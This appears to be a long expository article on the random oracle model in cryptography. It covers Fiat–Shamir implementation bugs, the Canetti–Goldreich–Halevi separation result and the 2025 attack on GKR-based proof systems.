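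RSA doesn't leave $s$ readable, and the flaw did not lead to an attack on RSA-OAEP. Shoup proved RSA-OAEP secure in the model for the exponent 3. A comment in the source code of OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, describes the problem and cites a new proof from December 2000. That proof assumes that $s$ is hard to recover from $f(s\,\|\,t)$, which for RSA is as hard as inverting the whole function. Boldyreva observed in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the guarantee is weak at practical key sizes because the reduction is not tight.

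Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe Manger's 2001 attack on some implementations. It used information about why a recipient had rejected a ciphertext, such as an error message or the time the rejection took, but the proof assumes that an adversary learns only that the recipient rejected it.

### Data left out of the hash

In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover must hash the whole conversation so far, including the statement to be proved. Many of the known failures came from programs that left part of this out of the hash.

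Schnorr's equation shows why this matters. In the signature scheme described earlier, the challenge is $H(m,a)$, without the public key $v$. That does not let anyone forge signatures under somebody else's key, because the key is already fixed. But suppose a prover may choose $v$, claims to know its discrete logarithm, and computes the challenge as $c=H(a)$. A cheater can pick an $a$ whose discrete logarithm it doesn't know, compute $c$, pick any $z$, and only then set

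$$v = \left(g^z a^{-1}\right)^{1/c},$$

where $1/c$ is the inverse of $c$ modulo $\ell$. The verifier's check $g^z = a\,v^c$ holds, although the cheater doesn't know the discrete logarithm of $v$.

*Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, by Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, lists the electronic voting systems Helios and sVote among the older examples of this error. In April 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed similar bugs in newer proof systems. Some such errors would have let a forger create unlimited money on a blockchain.

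Other programs hashed the statement but left out some of the prover's messages. SnarkJS is a library for SNARKs, which are short proofs that a computation was done correctly. From May 2021 to May 2023, its version of the PLONK proof system computed several challenges from only the latest message. A cheater could therefore change earlier messages without changing the challenge. Nearly 5,400 projects on GitHub used SnarkJS, though not necessarily its PLONK code. Nguyen and colleagues did not know whether anyone had lost money.

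A subtler error affected libraries for threshold signatures, in which several parties share a signing key so that no single party can steal the funds the key controls. The libraries joined each list of numbers into one string with a fixed separator, but the separator could also occur inside a number. With a comma as the separator, the lists ("1,2", "3") and ("1", "2,3") both become "1,2,3". A cheater could exploit this to rearrange its commitments after seeing the challenges. In 2023 researchers found the flaw in libraries from Binance, Taurus and Thorchain, among others, and showed that one malicious party could recover the whole key from a single signature.

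An audit in September 2023 found another omission in the verifier for Linea, a blockchain network, before its release. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, 2026) gives the details. To save work, the verifier used a random weight $u$ to combine two checks into one. In simplified form, it checked that $x+uy=0$ instead of checking that $x=0$ and $y=0$. This is safe if $u$ is random and chosen after $x$ and $y$. The program computed $u$ by hashing, but the hash left out two of the values that determine $x$ and $y$, so a cheater could learn $u$ first and then solve for values that made the forged proof pass every time. The maintainers of the underlying library, gnark, published a fix and a critical security advisory in October 2023.

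Such bugs have continued to appear. In May 2025 the Solana Foundation reported that a proof program on its blockchain had left some values out of the hash, which could have let an attacker mint certain tokens at will. The foundation knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the bug.

Bluetooth had a related problem outside the Fiat–Shamir transform. When two devices pair, they exchange points on an elliptic curve and compare a short code that depends on a hash. Lindell published a security proof in 2009 in which the devices hash the whole points. In the real protocol, the devices hashed only the $x$-coordinates, so an attacker between them could change the $y$-coordinates to zero without changing the code. In 2018 Biham and Neumann used this to make both devices agree on a key that the attacker knew, with 25% probability. Koblitz and Menezes think the case shows the danger of treating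 points on a curve as abstract objects without coordinates. They consider the record of this idealization worse than that of random oracles.

A perfect random oracle would not have prevented these failures, because it too returns the same challenge when the prover changes something that isn't in the oracle's input. Hashing also lets a cheater try new commitments on its own computer until one works, whereas a failed attempt in an interactive proof would expose it at once. Threshold libraries from ZenGo, Axelar and ING Bank used a proof that a cheater could pass about once in $2^{32}$ attempts in the most damaging version of the attack. A sound security proof in the random oracle model accounts for such retries by counting the adversary's hash queries.

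### Koblitz and Menezes's defence of the model

In *The Random Oracle Model* (2015), Koblitz and Menezes used the record to defend the model. They argued that there is no evidence that a protocol is weaker in practice merely because its proof needs a random oracle. They also gave examples of designers who introduced new weaknesses into protocols by changing them to avoid random oracles. In a later survey, they explained that changes made for the sake of a proof can make a protocol more complicated and open it to attacks outside the security model.

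Avoiding the random oracle can weaken a scheme's security. The proof for a signature scheme that Boneh and Boyen introduced in 2004 needs no random oracle but relies on a stronger assumption about discrete logarithms. Jao and Yoshida later showed that in most suitable groups of $p$ elements, an attacker with about $p^{1/5}$ signatures can recover the secret key in about $p^{2/5}$ steps, compared with about $p^{1/2}$ for solving the ordinary discrete logarithm problem. The loss of security is modest in practice. With $p$ near $2^{256}$, the attack takes about $2^{102}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$, but it needs about $2^{51}$ signatures.

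Koblitz and Menezes also argued that accepting random oracles lets designers depend less on random-number generators. If a faulty generator gives a Schnorr signer the same $k$ for two different messages, the two signatures reveal the secret key. EdDSA avoids this by computing $k$ from a hash of secret data and the message.

The record supports their claim about the schemes in use, but it is weaker evidence about the model in general. Standards bodies usually adopt a scheme only after years of public attempts to break it, so the schemes in use are a selected sample. A scheme with a misleading proof may have failed during that review or never been used. The good record therefore reflects random-oracle proofs combined with public scrutiny, and it is hard to say how much the proofs contributed.

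The record also contains fewer independent tests than the billions of devices running these schemes would suggest, because most of the schemes follow a handful of designs and use the same few hash functions. For example, if there were twelve independent designs, each with a 22% chance of a failure that would have been discovered by now, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

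Some failures may also have stayed secret. In 2012 analysts discovered that the Flame espionage software had passed as genuine Microsoft software by using an MD5 collision, produced by a method nobody had published. MD5 was already known to be weak, but an attacker who broke a scheme despite its random-oracle proof would have the same reason to keep the method secret.

Koblitz and Menezes also wrote ten years before the 2025 attack on a Fiat–Shamir protocol in practical use. Ciobotaru and colleagues note that even hashing the full statement may not be enough to prevent that attack.

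## How can a scheme be secure with a random function and insecure with every real one?

Unlike a random oracle, every real hash function has a short program that computes it. Canetti and colleagues used this difference to build a signature scheme that reveals the signer's secret key to anyone who can write down the hash function's program. A few years earlier, complexity theorists had found a simpler failure of the same kind that involved no schemes or attackers.

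### The random oracle hypothesis

The complexity class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Complexity theorists also study how these classes would compare if every machine could query the same oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay showed in 1975 that P and NP are equal with one oracle and different with another, so no argument that works for every oracle can settle whether P equals NP.

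Earlier work used specially designed oracles. Bennett and Gill (1981), in *Relative to a Random Oracle A, P^A != NP^A != co-NP^A*, used a random one. They put each string into a set $A$ with probability one half and let machines check whether a string belongs to $A$. P and NP then differ with probability 1, or "for almost every oracle". A random set has no structure that could favour one class over another, so Bennett and Gill conjectured that relations between classes that hold for almost every oracle also hold without an oracle (the random oracle hypothesis).

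Most results about random oracles agreed with what complexity theorists already believed. Kurtz published some simple counterexamples to the random oracle hypothesis in 1982, but Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues recall in *Relativization* that researchers did not find them compelling enough to give it up.

A more convincing counterexample came from interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP is the class of problems for which an all-powerful but untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that the answer is yes. The verifier may toss coins, and it must accept with probability above 2/3 when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, it must accept with probability below 1/3, whatever the prover does. By 1990, Shamir had proved that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and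 Nisan.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor et al., 1992) proves that the two classes differ with a random oracle. It uses the problem of deciding whether $A$ contains an odd number of strings of length $n$. A machine with polynomial memory can query all $2^n$ strings in turn and track the parity in a single bit. A verifier has time for only a small fraction of these queries. If $n=100$, a million queries cover at most a million of about $10^{30}$ strings.

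The prover knows the parity, but the verifier cannot check it. Suppose the number is odd and the prover convinces the verifier with probability above 2/3. The verifier queries almost every string with probability below 1/3. Adding one such string to $A$ if it is missing, or removing it if it is present, makes the number even. A prover that acts as if nothing had changed still succeeds with probability above $2/3-1/3=1/3$, which the definition of IP forbids. The verifier is therefore wrong for at least one of the two oracles.

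Pairing oracles this way shows that any particular verifier is wrong for at least a third of them at each sufficiently large $n$. The probability that it is right at $i$ suitably spaced lengths is at most $(2/3)^i$, so the probability that it is always right is zero. Since there are countably many verifiers, the probability that any of them works is also zero.

A verifier can check much more when there is no oracle. Each step of an ordinary computation depends only on a few symbols near the machine's current position. As Hartmanis and colleagues explain, this lets us describe a whole computation compactly, and Shamir's proof turns the description into polynomials that a verifier can test. An oracle's answer depends on the entire query, so a computation that uses an oracle has no such description.

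The hypothesis is also sensitive to small changes in definitions. Suppose the verifier only has to accept with probability above 1/2 when the answer is yes and below 1/2 when it is no, however small the margin. Chang and colleagues showed that the resulting class equals PSPACE with any oracle or none. A random oracle therefore gives the right prediction for this class but the wrong one for IP. Chang and colleagues left open whether anyone can identify a kind of problem for which random oracles predict reliably.

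### Rare relations

Cryptographers replace the oracle with a program. Bellare and Rogaway had already noted that, for any one hash function $f$, a designer can build a protocol that fails when $f$ replaces the oracle. In an example from Canetti and colleagues, a party receives a message $m$, queries the oracle at $m$, and reveals its private input if the answer equals $f(m)$. The party almost never reveals its input with a random oracle, but always does when $f$ replaces it.

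To rule out such easy examples, Canetti and colleagues let users pick the hash function at random from a family after the designer has fixed the protocol. The family has one efficiently computable function $f_s$ for each seed $s$, as with pseudorandom functions, but here everyone knows the seed. For example, $f_s(x)$ could be the SHA-256 digest of $s$ followed by $x$.

They then asked whether any family has a property that seems much weaker than behaving like a random oracle. They call a relation $R$ between inputs and outputs *evasive* if no efficient algorithm with access to a random oracle $O$ can find an input $x$ such that the pair $(x, O(x))$ is in $R$, except with negligible probability. For example, "the output is all zeros" is evasive, but "the output begins with a zero" is not, because about half of all inputs satisfy it. Any relation that pairs each input with only a tiny fraction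 of the possible outputs is evasive.

A family is *correlation intractable* if, for every evasive relation $R$, an efficient algorithm that receives a random seed $s$ has only a negligible chance of finding an $x$ with $(x, f_s(x))$ in $R$. The Fiat–Shamir transform seems to rely on something similar. In many protocols, a prover who makes a false claim can answer only a few of the challenges after any given commitment. To cheat, the prover has to find a commitment that hashes to one of those challenges.

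No family is correlation intractable. Given a family, let $R$ be the set of pairs $(s, f_s(s))$ for all seeds $s$. Each string is related to at most one output, so $R$ is evasive. But anyone who knows the seed $s$ can choose $x = s$, and then $(x, f_s(x))$ is in $R$. Requiring the property only for relations that can be checked efficiently doesn't help, because $R$ is one of them.

### A signature scheme that gives away its key

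Canetti and colleagues used such relations to turn a secure signature scheme into an insecure one. If a message and its hash form a pair in $R$, the signer returns the secret key instead of a signature, and recipients accept anything as a signature on that message. Signing and verification are unchanged for all other messages. If $R$ consists of the pairs $(s, f_s(s))$ for one family, an attacker can ask for a signature on the seed and receive the secret key. Users could avoid this attack by choosing a different family.

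For one scheme to fail with every family, the message has to specify the hash function. The signer reads each message $m$ as the text of a program and does the following:

1. It runs the program $m$ with the text of $m$ as its input, and calls the result $y$.
2. It computes the hash $H(m)$.
3. If $y = H(m)$, it returns the secret key. Otherwise it signs $m$ in the ordinary way.

Suppose $H$ is a random oracle with 256-bit outputs. The program in the message cannot query the oracle, so its output $y$ is a fixed value, while $H(m)$ is uniformly random. They agree with probability at most $2^{-256}$. An attacker who tries $2^{80}$ messages therefore obtains the key in this way with probability at most

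$$2^{80}\cdot 2^{-256} = 2^{-176}.$$

Unless this event occurs, the scheme behaves exactly like the secure scheme it came from, so the change raises the chance of a forgery by at most $2^{-176}$.

Now suppose $H$ is a real hash function. The attacker writes out a program that computes $H$, including the seed if there is one, and submits it as the message $m$. The signer runs the program on $m$, then hashes $m$ itself, and gets $H(m)$ both times, so it reveals the key. The attacker can also forge a signature on $m$ without contacting the signer, since recipients accept anything as a signature on this message.

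A toy hash function illustrates the difference. It returns the last digit of its input's length, which the Python formula `len(x)%10` computes. The formula is itself nine characters long, so its hash is 9, and running the formula on its own text also gives 9. A random oracle with one-digit outputs would match the formula's output on this text only one time in ten.

The attacker submits the hash function's own code, so the attack doesn't need a collision or any other weakness in the function, and switching to a better function wouldn't stop it. The attack fails against a random oracle only because a random oracle has no code to submit.

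The bound of $2^{-176}$ assumes that the program's output and the hash are independent. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary messages even with SHA-256, since a message chosen without regard to the hash function is very unlikely to be a program that outputs its own digest. The assumption is wrong for a message that contains the code of SHA-256. Testing the scheme on random messages would therefore not reveal the problem, although an attacker can construct a bad message immediately.

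### Hash functions of every running time

The signer described so far needs a time limit, because it runs any program it receives, and some programs take very long or never stop. A one-second limit would still leave the scheme breakable with SHA-256 and other common hash functions, which process a short message in far less time. But the theorem covers all efficient hash functions, meaning those that run in polynomial time.

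No single polynomial limit on the signer's running time works for every hash function. If the signer stops after $n^{10}$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input, it can't finish testing a hash function that needs $n^{11}$ steps. A limit of $n^{\log_2 n}$ eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it also allows the signer to take more than polynomial time ($2^{100}$ steps for $n=1024$). A scheme whose honest signer may need that long doesn't count as efficient, so its failure would not prove the theorem.

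Canetti and colleagues solved this problem by having the attacker do the computation and supply a computationally sound proof (CS proof) of the result, a tool Micali had introduced in 1994. A CS proof is a short string showing that a given program accepts a given input within $t$ steps. Checking it takes time polynomial in the logarithm of $t$. With $n=1024$ and $t=2^{100}$, the checking time grows with a power of 100 instead of with $2^{100}$. The time to produce the proof depends on how long the program actually runs, not on the limit $t$.

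In the final scheme, a message contains a program, a seed and a proof. The signer hashes the program and seed, but not the proof, because the proof is about the digest. It then checks whether the proof shows that the program, run on its own text and the seed, outputs this digest within $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps. If the proof is valid, the signer returns the secret key. If the scheme uses a real hash function, an attacker can produce a valid proof in polynomial time, because the function itself runs in polynomial time.

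With a random oracle, an attacker can try to pass the check either by finding a program that outputs its own digest or by producing a valid proof of a false claim. Each attempt at the first succeeds with probability at most $2^{-256}$. Micali's construction of CS proofs makes the second almost impossible, but it also relies on a random oracle. The scheme obtains separate oracles for the digest, the proof and the ordinary signature by adding a different prefix to each type of query.

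The proof system can use a random oracle without making the argument circular. The theorem is about what can go wrong when somebody replaces the oracle, but the scheme needs the proofs to be trustworthy only while the oracle is random. Once a real hash function takes its place, the attacker proves a true claim, and Micali's system accepts honest proofs of true claims whatever function replaces the oracle. The attack therefore works even if false claims can then be proved too.

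This completes the theorem for signatures. The theorem needs no unproven assumption, because a random oracle is enough to build the secure scheme that the construction starts from. The same method works for public-key encryption if some encryption scheme is secure in the random oracle model. The altered scheme sends a message unencrypted when the message contains a valid proof of this kind. Canetti and colleagues added that the technique applies to practically any cryptographic application.

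### Can shorter inputs prevent the attack?

The attack requires an input long enough to contain the hash function's description. Canetti and colleagues therefore considered families that users apply only to inputs shorter than the seed. They proved that these families also fail to be correlation intractable if the input and output together are noticeably longer than the seed.

Longer seeds do not help either if a relation may involve many inputs at once, because an attacker can feed in the seed one bit at a time. With a 256-bit seed, it can use 256 nine-bit inputs, each consisting of a position and the bit of the seed at that position. The relation holds if the 256 outputs are exactly those of the function with that seed, so the real function always satisfies it. If outputs have 256 bits, a random oracle matches any particular seed with probability $2^{-65536}$, so it matches at least one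 of the $2^{256}$ seeds with probability at most $2^{-65280}$.

This still did not rule out families with long seeds in applications that bound the total length of the inputs and outputs in advance. Fiat–Shamir signatures have no such bound, because a signer chooses the seed once and then signs an unlimited number of messages.

A positive result by Nissim, which Canetti and colleagues included in their paper, fixes the relation in advance instead. His seed is a list of random candidate outputs. For an input $x$, the function returns the first candidate that is not related to $x$. Suppose that inputs and outputs have 256 bits, that each input is related to at most half of the outputs, and that the list has 400 candidates. The probability that any input at all is related to every candidate is then at most

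$$2^{256}\cdot 2^{-400} = 2^{-144}.$$

Computing this function involves checking the relation, so it takes more work than checking the relation alone. In the attack on the signature scheme, checking the relation involves running the hash function, so the relation takes more work than the function. Later constructions of correlation-intractable hash functions also limit the relations they cover.

### What the three authors concluded

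Before the theorem, cryptographers widely believed that a scheme proven secure in the random oracle model had no structural flaws, so any attack would have to exploit a specific defect in the hash function. The altered signature scheme refutes this, but its three inventors disagreed about what to do with the model and wrote separate conclusions to the paper.

Canetti concluded that the random oracle model is a bad abstraction. Cryptographers make other simplifications, such as ignoring operating systems and user interfaces, but he considered these sound because a protocol that is secure in the simplified setting has at least one secure implementation. The random oracle model gives no such assurance. He also pointed out that someone could break every implementation of a scheme without solving the hard problem on which its proof relies. He proposed identifying specific useful properties of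 the oracle that real functions can have. After researchers attacked a practical Fiat–Shamir protocol in 2025, he suggested in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) that it might be time to revisit many other results that cryptographers think they have proved.

Goldreich objected that nobody had ever justified inferring security with a real function from security with a random oracle, and he thought this should have been clear before the theorem. He considered the model useful as a sanity check, because designers should discard a scheme that is insecure even with a random oracle, but he did not accept that passing the check is evidence of security. He even advised against publishing proofs in the model for the time being, because he expected the harm from readers' misconceptions to outweigh the benefit of the check.

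Halevi wanted to explain the model's apparent success, and he rejected pure luck as the reason. He thought the success might be illusory, because attacks that work even with a random oracle are usually easier to find, and attacks that work only against the real function might take longer to appear. He thought this explanation would become less plausible with each year that passed without such an attack. Alternatively, the schemes in use might share some unidentified feature that makes the method work for them. For standards, he preferred schemes with random-oracle proofs to schemes without them.

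Halevi's practical advice is easier to defend than Goldreich's refusal to count a passed check as evidence. If the check rejects many insecure schemes and few secure ones, then a scheme that passes is more likely to be secure than one that nobody has checked. The theorem doesn't establish how much more likely, and Goldreich is right that the proof doesn't imply that the real scheme is secure.

### Is the scheme too contrived to matter?

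Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and did not claim that any published scheme had the same problem. Their signer treats messages as programs and reveals its key when one of them passes a test, which no sensible designer would allow. RSA-PSS and EdDSA don't do this, so the theorem alone is little reason to doubt them.

But one counterexample, however odd, is enough to refute the general rule that a scheme with a random-oracle proof is secure with a good hash function. Anyone who wants to keep the rule has to say which schemes it covers. Bellare and Rogaway's requirement that the protocol be independent of the hash function doesn't exclude this scheme under any ordinary reading of "independent", because a designer can write the scheme down without a hash function in mind, and it will fail even with hash functions invented later.

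Limiting the rule to natural schemes is reasonable advice but not a precise condition. Halevi noted that the same technique can alter almost any scheme without affecting its security in the model. A condition that separates safe schemes from unsafe ones would therefore have to accept the original and reject the altered version, although both have valid proofs. A reviewer can at least check whether the hash function's own code could enter the scheme and affect its behavior. An ordinary signature scheme treats a message as a string of bits and never runs it as code. Proof systems that certify the results of arbitrary programs must handle code routinely, so the objection that nobody would build a scheme that runs its input is much weaker for them.

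## Have such failures reached protocols that people use?

In January 2025 three researchers published an attack on a proof system of a kind that blockchain companies already used in their products. Until then, the schemes known to be secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function either had an artificial part, like the signer in Canetti and colleagues' scheme, or were natural but had a specialised goal.

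### Counterexamples from 2001 to 2022

In Barak's 2001 zero-knowledge protocol, a prover can succeed either by knowing the secret or by committing in advance to a program that predicts the verifier's next message. An honest verifier's message is a fresh random string, so a prover in a real conversation has no realistic chance of predicting it. The protocol includes the second method so that one can prove the verifier learns nothing. Anyone who has the verifier's code can use the second method to write a convincing conversation without the secret, so the conversation can't reveal the secret.

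The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes, so the verifier's code becomes just the hash function. Everyone has that function, so everyone can cheat. Ananth, Bhaskar and colleagues explain in *On the (In)security of Fischlin's Paradigm* that Barak's techniques don't give a three-message protocol, which the transform needs to produce a signature scheme. In 2003 Goldwasser and Kalai used further tools to build a secure three-message identification scheme that the transform turns into a forgeable signature scheme, whichever hash function is used. But a designer who only wants to identify users has no reason to include a second way to succeed.

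*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) illustrates the idea with a toy protocol. A prover claims to know an input $w$ for which a circuit $C$ outputs a string of ones. The verifier receives a digest of $C$ and a commitment to $w$, then sends a random challenge $\rho$, and the prover reveals $C$ and $w$. The verifier accepts if $C(w)$ is either all ones or a zero followed by $\rho$. With a random 256-bit challenge, a cheater meets the second condition with probability $2^{-256}$. If the challenge is a hash, the cheater can choose a circuit that computes this hash and outputs it after a zero. The verifier then always accepts, even though the circuit never outputs all ones.

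Fischlin proposed an alternative to the Fiat–Shamir transform in 2005. His prover runs several copies of a protocol and, in each copy, tries one challenge after another until a hash of the commitments, the challenge and the answer ends in enough zeros. The hash function is applied only to finished conversations, so Goldwasser and Kalai's counterexample did not seem to apply, but Ananth and colleagues found another. They added a mode in which the prover sends the verifier a hash function, and the verifier accepts only the first challenge that passes the zeros test under that function. A cheater who sends the same hash function that Fischlin's transform uses then passes both checks at once. The attack covers all hash functions whose running time is below a bound fixed in advance, and the bound can be large enough to include functions such as SHA-1. Again, no ordinary protocol would contain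 the extra mode.

In 2002, Nielsen asked in *Separating Random Oracle Proofs from Complexity Theoretic Proofs* whether a natural encryption scheme is *non-committing*. The sender transmits $f(x)$ and $H(x)\oplus m$, where $f$ is a trapdoor permutation and $m$ is the message. The scheme closely resembles one that Bellare and Rogaway published in 1993. To show that it is non-committing, a simulator must produce a fake ciphertext without knowing the message, then explain the fake as an encryption of the real message if an attacker later breaks into the recipient's computer.

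With a programmable oracle, the simulator sends $f(x)$ and a random string $r$. Once it learns $m$, it sets $H(x)=r\oplus m$. With a real hash function, it can adjust only the recipient's secret key. Each key decrypts a given ciphertext to a single message, so with 256-bit keys the ciphertext can decrypt to at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1024}$ possible 1024-bit messages. Nielsen concluded that no scheme without an oracle can meet the goal if the recipient publishes a key once and then receives unlimited data without replying. The example is limited by its goal, which Nielsen called less standard than ordinary secrecy. The altered encryption scheme of Canetti and colleagues, by contrast, loses ordinary secrecy.

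Two later results applied to designs closer to those in use. In 2004 Bellare, Boldyreva and Palacio studied a simple variant of ElGamal encryption meant for sending the key to a faster cipher. They showed that the combination is secure with every secure cipher if the hash function is a random oracle, but that for any real hash function it is insecure with some secure cipher. They constructed these ciphers specifically to expose the failure. In 2015 Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach studied general methods for strengthening encryption, including the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, a variant of which gives ML-KEM its re-encryption check. They showed that if a strong form of program obfuscation exists, then for any hash function the transform makes some secure encryption schemes insecure. These schemes are also special constructions, and the result gives no attack on ML-KEM.

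In 2019, Bartusek and colleagues came closer still by attacking the standard way of building proofs from hash functions. In Kilian's version, the prover writes a long proof, hashes it in a tree down to a short root, and opens the positions that the verifier picks at random. The attack needs at least one contrived component, such as a hash function for the tree that is collision resistant but contains machinery that helps a cheater prove things about the Fiat–Shamir hash function.

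In 2022, Branco, Döttling and Dujmovic found a natural scheme that fails with every hash function, but it was for a specialised goal called incompressible encryption. This kind of encryption protects a message from an attacker who could not store the whole ciphertext, even if the secret key leaks later. In a 2023 cryptography lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer could still tell students that nobody had found a natural, real-world protocol with a random-oracle proof that turned out to be insecure.

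### What the GKR proof system checks

According to Quanta Magazine, the attack that changed this grew out of a bounty planned by the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. The bounty was for attacks on Fiat–Shamir proofs that use a hash function called Poseidon. In October 2024 the foundation asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review a draft of the announcement. He thought the wording was too loose, because cryptographers had known for decades about contrived protocols that fail with any hash function. He was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers had not heard of these protocols. He began working with two of those cryptographers, and they published their results in *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025).

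They targeted a proof system based on GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. The system lets a prover convince others that a program gives a certain output on an input that only the prover has. Blockchains are very slow, so they leave most computation to outside computers and need such proofs to accept the results without trusting those computers.

The program is an arithmetic circuit $C$, made of layers of additions and multiplications in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. The number of layers is the circuit's depth. The secret input is called the witness. To prove that some witness $w$ satisfies $C(w)=y$, the parties proceed as follows.

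1. They agree on the circuit $C$. The verifier keeps only a short digest of it, written $\langle C\rangle$, to avoid reading the whole circuit for each proof.
2. The prover sends the claimed output $y$ and a short commitment $\alpha$ to the witness.
3. The verifier picks a random field element $r$ and reduces the claimed output to one number. If $y$ consists of two elements $y_0$ and $y_1$, this number is the height at $r$ of the line that passes through $y_0$ at 0 and $y_1$ at 1: $$\hat y(r) = y_0(1-r)+y_1 r.$$
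4. The prover and verifier turn the claim about this number into a claim about the layer below, at a new random point. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the witness.
5. The prover uses the commitment to show that the witness has the value that the last claim requires.

For longer outputs, the line in step 3 becomes a polynomial in several variables, called the multilinear extension of the output.

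If the prover lies about the output, the claimed line differs from the true one. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so in a field with about $2^{128}$ elements the chance that $r$ falls on that point is about $2^{-128}$. For any other $r$, the prover enters step 4 with a false claim, which the later steps are very likely to expose. But if $r$ does fall on the meeting point, that claim is true even though the output is false, and the prover can finish the proof honestly.

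To remove the interaction, the prover computes the challenge as $r = h(\langle C\rangle, y, \alpha)$, where $h$ is the Fiat–Shamir hash function, and obtains the later challenges in the same way. The hash covers the circuit, the claimed output and the commitment, so the system avoids the bugs described earlier, in which programs left data out of the hash. It is also provably secure in the random oracle model.

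### A circuit that computes its own challenge

A cheater needs $r$ to be the point where the claimed line meets the true one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in his blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* that computing $r$ first and then adapting the circuit doesn't work. Changing the circuit changes its digest, and changing the witness changes its commitment, so either change produces a new challenge $r$.

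Khovratovich and colleagues instead let the circuit compute the challenge while it runs. Their circuit $C^*$ takes a witness $w$ and does the following:

1. It treats $w$ as the digest of a circuit.
2. It computes the commitment $\alpha = \mathrm{comm}(w)$.
3. It computes $\gamma = h(w, (0,0), \alpha)$.
4. It outputs the pair $(\gamma, \gamma-1)$.

The two outputs always differ by one, so no witness makes the circuit output $(0,0)$. The cheater falsely claims that one does, and commits to the circuit's own digest $\langle C^*\rangle$ as the witness. This isn't circular, because the code of $C^*$ contains neither the digest nor the challenge, and the digest doesn't cover the witness. The cheater can therefore write the circuit, compute its digest, and then use that digest as the witness.

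With this witness, the circuit computes

$$\gamma = h\big(\langle C^*\rangle, (0,0), \mathrm{comm}(\langle C^*\rangle)\big),$$

which is exactly the formula for the verifier's challenge, so $\gamma = r$. The true output $(\gamma,\gamma-1)$ corresponds to the line

$$\gamma(1-X) + (\gamma-1)X = \gamma - X,$$

and this line is zero at $X=\gamma$. The claimed output $(0,0)$ corresponds to a line that is zero everywhere. The two lines therefore meet at the challenge, and the cheater completes the remaining steps honestly.

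In a field of 17 elements, suppose that the hash is $\gamma=5$. The circuit actually outputs $(5,4)$, and its line is $5-X$. At the challenge 2, this line has the value 3, so a prover who claims $(0,0)$ would have to defend the false statement that the value is 0. The line is zero only at 5. A random challenge would be 5 with probability 1/17, but the hashed challenge is 5 because the circuit has computed the same hash. In a field of realistic size, using the hashed challenge raises the probability of hitting the line's zero from about $2^{-128}$ to 1.

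The random oracle proof fails here because it assumes that the challenge is independent of the circuit's output. This is true in the random oracle model, where a circuit cannot query the oracle. Arnon and Yogev examined what happens if circuits can contain gates that query it. Attacks like the one on their toy protocol then succeed even though the function is perfectly random. So the attack can work even if the outputs of $h$ have no detectable bias or pattern, as long as the statement to be proved can depend on $h$, which the usual proof rules out.

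### The depth condition

The circuit $C^*$ has to evaluate both the commitment scheme and the hash function. If these take circuits of depth $d_{\mathrm{comm}}$ and $d_h$, the attack works on any version of the proof system that accepts circuits of depth

$$d \ge d_{\mathrm{comm}} + d_h + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a small fixed number of extra layers.

This makes the theorem slightly weaker than the one for signatures, where a single scheme fails with every efficient hash function. Here, each hash function has some version of the proof system that fails with it, one that allows circuits deep enough to compute the function. A version with a fixed depth limit could still be secure with a hash function that its circuits are too shallow to compute.

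However, practical designs tend to meet the condition, because designers want proof systems that can handle large computations and hash functions that take little computation. Poseidon in particular is intended for hashing inside algebraic proof systems. In recursive proofs, where one proof certifies that another was checked correctly, the circuit has to compute the Fiat–Shamir hash function in normal use. Khovratovich and colleagues point out that circuits containing these components are therefore quite common.

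In the basic attack, the cheater chooses the circuit after learning the exact hash function and commitment scheme, including any random salt. Khovratovich and colleagues sketch attacks that get around two possible defenses, fixing the circuit earlier and banning circuits that contain the hash function's code. One uses a universal circuit, which runs any program given in its witness. The cheater supplies a program that can reproduce its own code and compute the challenge. This circuit doesn't depend on the hash function, but it is so deep that the attack is inefficient. Another version runs any GKR circuit described in the witness and works if the commitment to a sum is the sum of the commitments, as in some schemes based on elliptic curves.

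### Changing a circuit without changing its function

An attacker gains little by proving that a useless circuit outputs $(0,0)$, so Khovratovich and colleagues extended the attack to circuits that do useful work. Given almost any circuit $C$, an input $x^*$ and a desired output $y^*$, they construct another circuit that computes the same function as $C$, together with an accepted proof that it outputs $y^*$ on $x^*$ for some witness. The main restriction is that the witness must be long enough to hold the circuit's digest.

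The new circuit first computes the correct output $y = C(x,w)$ and a number $\gamma$. It then passes the four values $(\gamma,\gamma-1,y,y^*)$ to a small selection circuit, which computes

$$(a-b)(c-d)+d$$

from its inputs $a,b,c,d$. Since $a-b=1$, the result is always $c$, the correct output $y$. The number $\gamma$ has no effect on it.

In the proof, the cheater pretends that the four values were $(0,0,y,y^*)$. With these values $a-b=0$, so the selection circuit would output $d$, the false result $y^*$. The verifier tests the values at a point determined by hashing, and the true and pretended values agree whenever the first coordinate of this point is $\gamma$. The circuit therefore simulates the relevant part of the proof, including the hashing, and sets $\gamma$ to the resulting first coordinate. From then on, the cheater again has a true claim to prove.

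Quanta Magazine illustrates this with a program that grades homework. The altered program gives every student the same grade as the original program would, but a student who knows how it was altered can produce an accepted proof that wrong answers received the grade "correct". Testing the program wouldn't uncover the problem, because its outputs are right on all inputs. An auditor would have to find it in the code, and Khovratovich and colleagues warn that obfuscation can make this difficult. They don't expect the attack to work on very simple circuits with one standard form, such as those that only multiply a list of numbers.

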